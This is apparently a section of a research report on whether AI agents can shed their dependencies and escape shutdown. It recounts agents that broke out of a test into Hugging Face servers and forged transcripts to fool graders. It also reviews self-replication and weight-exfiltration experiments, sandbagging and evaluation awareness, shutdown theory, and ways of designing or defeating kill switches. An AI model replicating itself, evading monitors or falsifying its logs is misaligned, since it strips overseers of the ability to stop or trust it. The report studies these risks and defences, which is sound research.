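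By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down and the weights were locked. On July 25, the company stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On July 29, it found and shut down one more version from the same family that was still receiving a little traffic.

OpenAI moved the weights to restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original locations and began replacing the keys that protected them. Locking up the weights is the most complete stop available to a model's developer, because no new agent can start without a copy. But even on its own computers, OpenAI took ten days after the first stop to find every running version. Nobody has reported that the last version was doing harm, but the delay shows that a developer may not have a complete list of what it needs to turn off.

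### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts, but these monitors did not cover the tests. The company now requires monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It believes its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

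That estimate comes from OpenAI's own tests, which it ran after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert also might not have been enough to stop the run, since OpenAI received an alert on June 27, investigated it and let the run continue.

The 30-minute rule for responders addresses this weakness more directly. OpenAI says the system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, it pages responders at any hour, and they then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false or pause the activity.

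The two intervals could add up to an hour. That would have been soon enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of servers. On July 19, a pause within 30 minutes of the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the company's secrets.

The rule might not have changed the June 27 decision. The alert was genuine, but responders would have had to pause the run only if OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most severe. In August, OpenAI was still developing its framework for ranking alerts.

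OpenAI is also building a tool that can stop tests across its systems by type of agent or task, and another that ends a test automatically if nobody answers a page. It is clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. OpenAI adopted these changes voluntarily. The AI Kill Switch Act, covered in a later section, followed the incident.

Other changes make it harder for agents to get out. High-risk tests now run in stronger sandboxes behind two separate layers of network control, so a flaw in one shared service should no longer give agents a route to the internet. OpenAI also paused some training to strengthen security, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold at the end of August.

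### Where the accounts differ

The most important disagreement is about the agents' records. Agents developed ways to make a transcript show a false result, or a different command from the one the computer ran. Wijk and colleagues found such fakes in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. But OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see.

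Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different record, but neither account explains the difference. The fakes the investigators found were small experiments, which the agents meant to use against the automated grader. Still, anyone who relies on monitoring to decide when to stop an agent needs records that the agent cannot alter.

Other differences are smaller. Hugging Face's timeline shows the agents running commands with full control of the outside container from 04:01 on July 9, whereas OpenAI dates the first case it confirmed to 11:34. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI, dates the company's first contact with Hugging Face to July 16, a day earlier than the later technical report. Hugging Face thought the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were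 more interested in the grader.

The outside investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their findings. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though agents using the same model had joined the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not question the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

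OpenAI has not publicly explained why so many agents stopped on July 12, and it withheld details of how many agents it launched and how long it allowed them to run. The outside investigators covered only June 26 to July 13, and the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why staff let the run continue on June 27 and how they shut it down.

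## Tests of whether AI agents can supply themselves

The agents that attacked Hugging Face found extra computers and credentials, but they still relied on OpenAI's models running on OpenAI's machines. Researchers have tried to measure how close an agent could come to operating without such suppliers. They mostly use closed test environments, because an agent that succeeded on the open internet could be hard to stop.

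Most of the figures below measure whether an agent can obtain something when its instructions require it, not whether it would try on its own initiative. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, call the first capability and the second propensity. An agent with the capability but not the propensity is dangerous mainly if a person orders it to act.

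### RepliBench and its scores

RepliBench (Black et al., 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), breaks self-replication into parts and scores each one. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, setting up a copy on a new computer, and keeping the copy running there.

Air and colleagues report that the best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups. The scoring was generous. One success in ten attempts was enough to pass, so a model that succeeds 7 per cent of the time has about an even chance of passing. Repeated failure matters little in a test, but in real use a failed attempt to steal weights or open a bank account could alert somebody.

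AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, shows rapid improvement in the 11 of the 20 groups it tracks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. The leading models did best at obtaining computers and money, but struggled to set up a copy on a new machine and to keep their access to it.

RepliBench does not test whether a model can complete every stage of replication in sequence. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four independent stages would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. Retries would improve those odds, but a real agent would also have to avoid detection throughout. AISI judged in 2025 that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions.

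### A copy of the model

An agent running on a hosted model would have to steal the model's weights from its provider to copy itself, or else continue with a different model. RepliBench includes tasks on obtaining weights, but success in a simplified test does not show that an agent could steal them from a leading company's protected storage.

An agent does not need to steal weights to copy an open-weight model. Pan and colleagues found in 2025 that an agent using a fairly small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B, copied itself in 70 per cent of trials when it already had access to the destination computer. In May 2026 tests by Air and colleagues, agents broke into deliberately vulnerable servers and set up working copies of an open-weight model there. The success rate rose from 6 per cent for a Claude model released in May 2025 to 81 per cent for one released in February 2026.

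These results show that an agent can stop relying on its model provider, at least by switching to an open-weight model. The replacement may be weaker than the original hosted model, but it could be a worse problem for someone trying to stop the agent, because nobody can withdraw it the way a provider can turn off a hosted model.

### Computers

Two reports from the Shanghai AI Laboratory test whether agents copy themselves onto computers they can already use. One of them, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), rated 18 models green, yellow or red for several risks. For self-replication, most models were green, meaning suitable for routine use with monitoring. Some models that reason step by step before answering were yellow, which calls for stronger precautions, and none was red.

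In the 2025 experiment, agents managed an online service on a cluster, a group of computers that work together, and had to keep up with demand. Nobody explicitly told them to copy themselves. Larger models in the same family tended to replicate more, but some very capable models stayed within their limits while others of similar ability made copies uncontrollably. In a related 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure.

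In the updated version of the report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made the conditions harsher by having an automated process repeatedly remove copies of the service to free up computing resources. They told the agents to keep the service available and warned them that removals might happen. The table gives results for six of the 21 model configurations.

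| Model | Started at least one new copy | Set up a separate service to escape the removals | Made more than three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fourteen of the 21 configurations started a new copy in more than half of their runs, but only seven ever escaped the removals. The others typically kept adding copies where the process would delete them. All the rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten runs per configuration, so small differences between models mean little.

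The test also does not distinguish ability from inclination. Setting up a separate service counted both as completing the assigned task and as the most advanced stage of self-replication, so an agent that was only completing its task would get the same result as one trying to preserve itself. Making more copies than the task required is better evidence of a problem, though it could come from poor judgement rather than an aim to spread.

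None of these agents replaced its supplier of computers. The copies stayed on one cluster, so whoever ran the cluster could have deleted them all. RepliBench comes closer to testing independence, because its tasks include buying computing power from a cloud company. That would give an agent a new supplier, which could also cut it off.

### Money and identity

AISI reports results for obtaining money and computers together, so its published figures do not show how well models can raise money as a separate task. They also do not show whether an agent could earn a steady income. Air and colleagues put the rent for suitable processors at $1 to $2 an hour for the smaller open-weight models they tested, and $5 to $8 for the largest. Running one copy continuously would therefore cost about $700 to $5,800 a month. Completing a single paid task in a test does not show that an agent could cover that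 bill every month.

Identity checks were an obstacle for the models in the original RepliBench study. Banks and other financial companies use these "know-your-customer" checks to confirm who is opening an account. An AI agent has no passport or legal identity, so it would need to deceive the company or get a person to help. AISI's later report still lists identity checks among the benchmark's tasks but gives no separate score for them, so the overall improvement does not show whether models can now pass them.

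An agent can avoid an identity check by using an account that somebody else has already opened. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, so a strict check on new customers would not have stopped them.

### Action on the agent's own initiative

As of late 2025, AISI had seen no model spontaneously attempt to replicate in its tests. Other researchers have seen models try to copy their weights, but under conditions designed to give them a reason to. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. In the same year, Meinke and colleagues found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they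 would be replaced.

In experiments on resistance to shutdown, the Shanghai researchers found that a threat of termination could lead some models to try to replicate even when their instructions prohibited it.

These results show that the inclination can appear in some circumstances, but they don't measure how often those circumstances arise in ordinary use.

To complete an assigned task, an agent may also take resources nobody gave it. In an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against misuse for hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

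Although this incident was not an attempt at self-replication, it shows why a low rate of spontaneous replication is only partly reassuring. An agent with no interest in its own survival could still acquire computers or credentials if it found them useful, and defenders would then have more to cut off.

Inclination is even harder to measure when models recognise a test. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, tools that examine the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice by the model in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic does not say how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, it is unclear how far good behaviour in an audit predicts behaviour elsewhere.

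Models could also hide their abilities by deliberately underperforming. AISI found that some can do this when asked. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found none in which a model wrote that it intended to underperform, although in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The search relied mainly on what models wrote, so it could have missed a model that underperformed without saying so.

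### How test scores can mislead

Simulated services can make agents look more capable than they are. A simulated cloud company may accept an order that a real one would refuse, and it usually has no fraud team that learns from the first attempt. Real companies can also change their checks, whereas researchers keep a test's rules fixed so they can compare models. AISI warns that even a perfect RepliBench score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate in the real world.

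Weak defences have a similar effect. The servers in the May 2026 tests lacked protections that real companies commonly use, such as intrusion detection. The researchers also gave the agents their targets, whereas an agent in the wild would have to find a vulnerable server with processors powerful enough to run its model. Air and colleagues think finding one is probably the main bottleneck.

Most tests also end once the agent succeeds, without anyone trying to shut the copy down, so they do not show whether it would survive a determined response. Human operators rebuilt the Emotet botnet after its takedown, but a self-sufficient agent would have to do that work itself, and the RepliBench results suggest that keeping access was among the tasks models did worst in 2025.

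The age of the tested models has the opposite effect and probably makes the published scores too low for current agents. The original RepliBench results cover models available in early 2025, and AISI's trend figures end in summer 2025. Liu and colleagues published their report in February 2026, and parts of it cover newer models such as GPT-5.2, but the models in its replication test date from May 2025 or earlier.

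AISI also estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. If that pace continued, the length would have quadrupled between summer 2025 and December 2026. Replication needs other skills too, so this is only a rough guide to how outdated the published scores are.

Tests have had difficulty keeping up with models' abilities. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, though it sometimes misread detailed instructions. A better harness can also raise scores, and AISI acknowledges that its results may generally underestimate what models can do.

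It is unclear which errors are larger. The old scores probably understate agents' ability to complete a single step, such as installing a copy of an open-weight model. The tests give very little evidence about whether an agent could survive independently for months while companies and police try to stop it.

### What the newest system cards add

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes how the company tested the model and what risks it found, summarizes outside tests by METR (2026). The tests concern the model's ability to do AI research rather than supply itself. METR found the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Such skills might help an agent adapt a model to cheaper computers, but would not give it a bank account.

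In other documents, the developers express more concern, or at least more uncertainty, about independence. In a risk report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic named "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" as one of six specific ways the model could contribute to serious harm. Self-exfiltration is when a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control.

In its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, cautions that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings.

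Self-replication now has a smaller formal role in Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions. Anthropic's safety policy originally treated it as an ability that would trigger stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, the company downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer affects whether a model can be released.

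The companies may have had good reasons to reduce the role of replication, since it is only one way to lose control of a model and other abilities may give earlier warning. But they did so while AISI's scores were rising sharply. A developer that does not need a replication result to release a model also has less reason to publish one, which leaves outsiders relying on old scores while models change quickly.

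### Which dependencies the tests show agents replacing

The table below covers the six dependencies from the first section, plus long-term survival. "Replaced" means that agents managed without the original supplier in a controlled test, not that they could do so against real defences.

| Dependency | Result in public tests | Main limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Replaced, with open-weight models | Does not show theft of a leading hosted model's weights from secure storage |
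| Computers | Partly replaced | Simplified purchases, weakly defended servers, or copies confined to one cluster |
| Credentials and identity | Partly replaced | Agents obtained credentials from weak servers, but identity checks were an obstacle in 2025 and have no separate later score |
| Network and names | Untested | The test environment supplied the connection |
| Money | Partly replaced | Simplified tasks; no evidence of a lasting income |
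| Instructions | Partly replaced | Agents continued for hours after one instruction, but AISI saw none start to replicate spontaneously |
| Long-term survival against people trying to stop the agent | Untested | Models did poorly at keeping access even in simplified tasks |

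## Why an agent or its owner might remove a dependency

The tests in the previous section show agents replacing some of their suppliers when a task required it. Theorists have asked whether an agent would also have reasons of its own to do this. Most of their work concerns an agent that faces a shutdown order or expects one soon. But an agent could remove a dependency early, for example by getting its own copy of a model months before anyone wants to stop it. It would then never need to resist a shutdown order, because the people giving the order would have no supplier left to cut off. Its owner might make the same change for ordinary business reasons.

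### Staying in operation as a means to an end

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that most goals give an agent a reason to keep running. Even an agent with no survival instinct has this reason if it recognises that it cannot finish its task once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

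An agent may have reason to remove a dependency before anyone tries to cut it. Let p be the chance that someone will later cut the dependency, L the amount the agent would then lose by its own measure, and c the downside of removing it now, by the same measure. Removal is worthwhile if p × L is greater than c. The downside includes the money and time spent and the risk that someone notices the attempt and shuts the agent down sooner. An agent matching one evening's invoices has little to lose, so removal is rarely worth the trouble. An agent told to make as much money as possible, with no end date, has far more to lose, so even a small chance of shutdown could justify removal.

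In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it has turned against people. This threat does not guarantee good behaviour, because the AI would only have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before doing anything else.

Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed Omohundro's idea mathematically. In their model, shutdown is a state that leads only back to itself, so entering it closes off every other option. Averaged over many possible goals, an agent that plans far ahead does better by keeping its options open. They also conjectured that such agents would accumulate resources at other people's expense. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that they offered no extended argument for this conjecture, which matters most here because an agent has to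 acquire resources to replace a supplier.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that these arguments show much about real agents. An agent may have many goals, and one of them may be to respect people's wishes. Staying in operation could help with one goal and conflict with another, so nobody can predict the agent's choice without knowing how it weighs its goals.

Thorstad also criticises a result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that training settles an agent's behaviour only in the situations it met during training, and that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal consistent with that behaviour. In a new situation with many alternatives to shutdown, the agent would choose an alternative under most of those goals. Thorstad replies that people who have learned not to steal are not likely to steal an albino snake the first time they see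 one unattended. Current models also apply what they learned in training to new cases.

An agent might remove a shutdown point without any wish to survive. Software engineers treat a single point of failure as a fault to fix, and models learn from a great deal of their work. An agent that generalises well from that work might add a backup supplier as good practice, for example by renting a second server, which is not plainly wrong in the way theft is.

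Experiments have not settled the matter. Tests such as *ShutdownMod* (2026), which inserts a shutdown request into a recorded run, begin when the agent is told to shut down, so they don't measure what it would do months earlier.

### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. As Thorstad summarises their conditions, a corrigible agent would:

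- tolerate or help its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

Removing a dependency early clearly violates the last condition. An agent that quietly obtains its own copy of a model has reduced its programmers' power to stop it, even if it has obeyed every order so far. The repair condition goes further and rules out failing to restore a dependency that an accident has removed.

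The definition therefore covers the problem. Soares and colleagues also wanted the shutdown behaviour to carry over to any new subsystem the agent created. They reported that no proposal had been shown to satisfy all their conditions.

One proposal, which Armstrong explored in 2010, is to make the agent indifferent to the button. Suppose the agent values continuing its work at 100 and shutting down cleanly at 10. If its designers add a bonus of 90 that it receives when someone presses the button, it expects 100 either way and gains nothing by interfering. In general, the bonus is the most the agent could expect from its ordinary goal minus the most it could expect from its shutdown goal. The LessWrong entry *Utility indifference* reports that this version is now thought to be flawed. The subtraction is a warning sign because an agent may gain by making the subtracted quantity smaller.

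Even an agent that is perfectly indifferent to shutdown could escape it as a side effect of pursuing other goals. It would have no reason to disable the shutdown button, but also no reason to keep the button working. If it found a cheaper server where the button had no effect, it would move there to save money.

*Human Control* (2023) models shutdown as two decisions by the agent, one before the human gives an instruction and one after. An agent that removes a dependency early does so at the first decision, before there is an instruction to obey. The model also counts a system as shut down only when any sub-agents have stopped too, so an agent that halted on command after starting a copy elsewhere would not count as shut down.

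### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when an agent would want to keep its off switch. In their game, a robot considering an action can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot's only aim is to produce what the human values, but it is unsure what that is.

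Suppose an agent is considering a deal for its owner. It thinks the deal has a 60 per cent chance of gaining $1,000 and a 40 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Acting at once is worth $200 on average. An owner who always judges correctly would allow the deal only if it would make money, so waiting for the owner's decision is worth 60 per cent of $1,000, or $600. The table shows how the value of waiting changes if the owner sometimes makes the wrong choice.

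| Agent's choice | Owner is always right | Owner is wrong 20% of the time | Owner is wrong 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Wait for the owner | $600 | $400 | $100 |
| Switch itself off | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that if the human always chooses correctly and the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly, waiting for the human's decision is strictly better than acting immediately or switching itself off. The off switch is useful to the robot because a human who presses it reveals that the action would have been a mistake.

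The agent's incentive to wait for its owner weakens as it becomes more confident. In the example, waiting is no longer worthwhile if the owner is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. If the agent were 99 per cent sure that the deal was good, an owner's error rate above 1 per cent would be enough to make it act without asking. This is sometimes the right behaviour, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. But an agent that overestimates its own judgement would also deny a competent adult an off switch.

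Designers cannot solve this by making the agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because such an agent produces less value for its owner, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The result also assumes that the agent wants only what the human wants. Designers cannot simply give an agent that aim, and an agent with a different aim would learn nothing it cared about from the human's decision.

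The game has only one round, so the robot has no chance to prepare in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that the robot in their model can learn what the human values only from the human's choice. If it could learn this some other way, even a robot that still meant to serve its owner might disable the switch early, gather the information, and then decide for itself whether to act.

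In the game, a human's decision to switch the robot off is informative, but a random failure such as a lightning strike is not. In practice, a hosted model can become unavailable for either kind of reason, because the provider noticed misuse or because a cable broke. An agent devoted to its owner has good reason to keep its own copy of a model so that a broken cable doesn't interrupt the work, but the copy would also let the agent continue after the provider deliberately tried to stop it.

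### Agents that do not care how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has tried to remove an agent's motive to resist shutdown. He defines the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. In 2024 he proved that, under six assumptions about how an agent forms preferences and plans, an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects from continuing, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects from shutdown.

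Thorstad objects that the proof concerns what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat whatever it has picked up on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to continue but still stop when asked, especially if it took the request as a warning that something was wrong. This addresses the worry that an agent would defy an order, but not the worry that it would remove a dependency early, before anyone has given an order.

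*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent can prefer a good one-day run to a bad one-day run, but has no preference between a one-day run and a two-day run. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will ignore how likely each run length is when choosing what to do.

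Suppose the invoice agent from the first section matches 100 invoices a night and has a 50 per cent chance of running for a second night. Setting up a backup server on the first night would raise that chance to 90 per cent, but the agent would match 10 fewer invoices that night. An ordinary agent that maximises the expected number of matched invoices would set up the server, because doing so raises that number from 150 to 180. Thornley's agent compares runs of equal length. With the backup, it would match 90 invoices instead of 100 in a one-night run, and 190 instead of 200 in a two-night run. Both results are worse, so it doesn't set up the server.

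Of the approaches described here, this one deals most directly with early removal. The agent has no reason to give anything up to keep running longer, whether the threat is a minute or a year away. Some early evidence suggests that training can produce this effect. *Towards shutdownable agents* reports that training roughly halved the average probability that two language models would give something up to influence when they were shut down, from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama.

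The proposal does not cover dependencies that the agent has another reason to remove. If the new server also sped up the work enough to make up for the lost time, Thornley's agent would choose it even for a one-night run, and the owner could lose a shutdown point as a side effect. For the same reason, the agent would not use any resources to maintain a shutdown point, so people would have to do it.

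Thorstad's main complaint is that training an agent to be neutral about how long it runs makes it perform worse. In a simple game, an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game last longer. An agent trained to be neutral about the game's length presses the button only about half the time, even if a longer game would let it collect far more coins. Owners often want an agent to keep a service running, and some would reject an agent that made no effort to do so.

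### What owners gain

Owners may remove a dependency whatever the agent's own incentives are, often to make the agent more reliable. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) points out that many of the risks to a working agent come from the platforms it uses, which can suspend its account, limit its requests or change their policies. The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed that customers can lose a model through no fault of their own.

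Whether a hosted model or one the owner runs is cheaper or faster depends on the job. An owner whose agent works around the clock could save money by renting processors to run a smaller open-weight model, if that model is good enough and the rent is lower than the hosted model's fees. A model on the same machine as the agent avoids network delays and the provider's request limits, but the provider's better hardware may produce answers faster.

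Privacy matters more as agents gain access to more of their owners' lives. OpenClaw, a popular agent released in November 2025, runs on the owner's computer. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it is most useful with complete access to the owner's email, files and messaging apps. Some people would not want all that data to pass through another company's servers. Criminals and spies have a stronger reason to avoid an outside provider, because a provider that handles every request can report them.

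Running an agent at home can make it harder for the owner to stop. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, watched her OpenClaw agent start deleting her email in bulk. She sent it messages ordering it to stop, but it continued. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote. She had to run to the computer it was on, which was her only remaining shutdown point.

### Agents built so that nobody can stop them

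Some developers want to remove every outside party's power over an agent. Qu and colleagues describe a progression toward what they call a self-sovereign agent:

1. The agent uses tools, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts and computers. Revoking its credentials stops it.
2. The agent earns enough to cover its costs. Whoever hosts it can still shut it down.
3. The agent pays for new copies of itself on other machines. The group survives if copies appear faster than defenders remove them.
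4. The agent also changes its own methods when platforms act against it.

They say that no fully self-sovereign agent exists and that money is one obstacle. They cite a builder's report of an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. At the hourly rates that Air and colleagues estimate, renting processors to run a smaller open-weight model would cost $168 to $336 a week, so such an agent might barely pay for its own model.

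However, agents are quickly getting better at paid work. Qu and colleagues cite a success rate of 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, a test that uses real freelance projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model. The index measures the quality of the work, not whether an agent could find customers and make a profit.

Developers have already built partial versions on blockchains, which are shared records that many independent computers maintain. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that create their own cryptographic keys inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor. Nobody, including the person who launched the agent, can extract the keys, so only the agent can spend its money or sign in its name. On Spore.fun, launched in 2024, agents hold their own wallets and social media accounts, issue cryptocurrency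 tokens to pay their costs, and create successors.

A sealed key protects an agent's money and identity, but whoever operates the machine can still turn it off. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) therefore goes too far when it describes these agents as running "with no human able to reach in and stop them". Qu and colleagues add that most such agents depend on a single source of income, typically a novelty cryptocurrency, which makes them vulnerable to changes in platforms' policies.

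*Agent Inheritance Protocol* gives earning money as one reason an owner might give up control of an agent. People who buy the agent's tokens may want assurance that its owner cannot take the funds. Other developers may release an agent as an experiment, which Qu and colleagues compare with the early days of Bitcoin.

Profit also gives owners a reason to keep some control. Copies of an agent could each keep their own earnings or share a wallet with the developer, who could hinder them by withdrawing the money. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. An owner paid this way would remove shutdown points that other people control but keep one for themselves.

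*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining crypto and AI, and says that researchers still need to establish which of these threats are realistic.

### A stop for the owner that an enemy cannot use

An owner who has a private way to stop an agent must prevent other people from using it. This is already a problem for ordinary users. Krebs on Security reports that the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed on the internet. An outsider could use a badly configured page to read an agent's credentials and impersonate its owner.

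The problem is much harder for a military or intelligence agency whose agent operates inside an enemy's network. The agency needs to be able to halt the agent if it malfunctions or spreads to a hospital. The enemy would like to halt it too, and may have captured a copy to study. Each way of giving the owner a stop has a weakness:

- The owner can sign its stop commands, as botnet operators signed theirs. But the enemy can block the message, and sending it may reveal where the agent is or who owns it.
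- The owner can hide a secret trigger in the agent. It must stay hidden from anyone who examines a captured copy, and from the agent itself, which might otherwise learn to ignore it.
- A separate monitor can destroy the agent when it detects tampering or strange behaviour. This needs no contact with the owner, but an enemy who learns what sets it off can set it off deliberately.
- The agent can stop whenever it loses contact. An enemy then only has to cut the connection.

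Making an agent quick to stop limits the damage if it goes wrong, but also makes its mission more likely to fail. An agent that can evade an enemy's attempts to shut it down could also use those abilities against its owner.

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes an especially sharp case of this conflict, a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed a state's government or cut the country off from the internet. Such an agent could appeal to smaller countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons. It has to fail open, because it is meant to act after losing contact with its owner. Dubber and Lazar think competition would push states to deploy these agents before fully testing them, though they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous one.

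An agent might be too fragile to work without supervision. One reply to this objection is that WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion of damage even though they could not adapt at all. This shows that a program can be destructive without being robust. It is weaker evidence that an agent could keep operating for months, because registering one domain stopped most new copies of WannaCry within hours.

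### Why most businesses may keep their suppliers

Most commercial owners have little reason to want an unstoppable agent. The wholesale firm with the invoice agent gets a strong model from its provider without buying processors or hiring staff to maintain them. It also wants to be able to stop the agent, because courts generally hold the people who build or use such software responsible for the harm it does. Allen and colleagues find that decentralised infrastructure has seen little adoption in mainstream AI, and that its supporters still need to show where it can compete on cost.

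A firm worried about outages can open accounts with two model providers and switch between them instead of running its own model. This is probably a more common way to remove a dependency than any method theorists describe. It also makes the agent somewhat harder to shut down, because neither provider can stop it alone by refusing service.

Qu and colleagues reply that central control affects how common self-sovereign agents will be, not whether they can exist, and that even a few could do serious harm. That may be true, but the number still matters because defenders can give each agent far more attention when there are a few than when there are thousands. The commercial advantage of hosted models also varies with the task. A firm that needs the strongest model available has to rely on whoever runs it, but a firm that only wants to match invoices to deliveries may not need that model.

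## Designs that make an agent need outside permission to run

An owner whose agent has its own copy of a model has to add a shutdown point. Most published designs use a permission that expires, so nobody has to get a stop command through to the agent.

### Leases

The idea of a lease comes from file storage. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, studied computers that kept local copies of files from a central server. If the server changed a file while a computer was unreachable, that computer might keep using the old version. A lease solves this by giving the computer rights over its copy for a limited time.

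In one example, a workstation gets a ten-second lease on a program and can run its copy during that time without asking the server. Before the server installs a new version, it asks every leaseholder to agree. If one does not answer, the server waits at most ten seconds for that lease to expire, then installs the new version.

An agent's owner can use a lease in much the same way. Suppose the wholesale firm gives its invoice agent a ten-minute lease, which the agent renews every five minutes. A renewal at 12:00 lets it run until 12:10. If an employee revokes the agent's permission at 12:01, the permission server rejects the 12:05 renewal and the agent stops at 12:10. The agent stops at most ten minutes after its permission is revoked, and after seven and a half minutes on average.

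A lease can also stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. If the permission server fails just before the 12:05 renewal, the agent has five minutes left on its lease, so an outage any longer than that will stop it. If the server fails just after a renewal, the outage has to last ten minutes to stop the agent. If many agents renew at scattered times and keep retrying, a seven-minute outage will stop about 40 per cent of them.

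| Length of lease | Renewed every | Longest run after revocation | Shortest outage that can stop an innocent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | Just over 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 10 minutes | Just over 9 minutes |
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 1 hour | Just over 55 minutes |
| 3 days | 12 hours | 3 days | Just over 60 hours |

Renewing more often makes the agent more tolerant of outages without letting it run any longer after revocation, but it makes more work for the server. Ten thousand agents send about 167 requests a second if they renew every minute, compared with 33 if they renew every five minutes.

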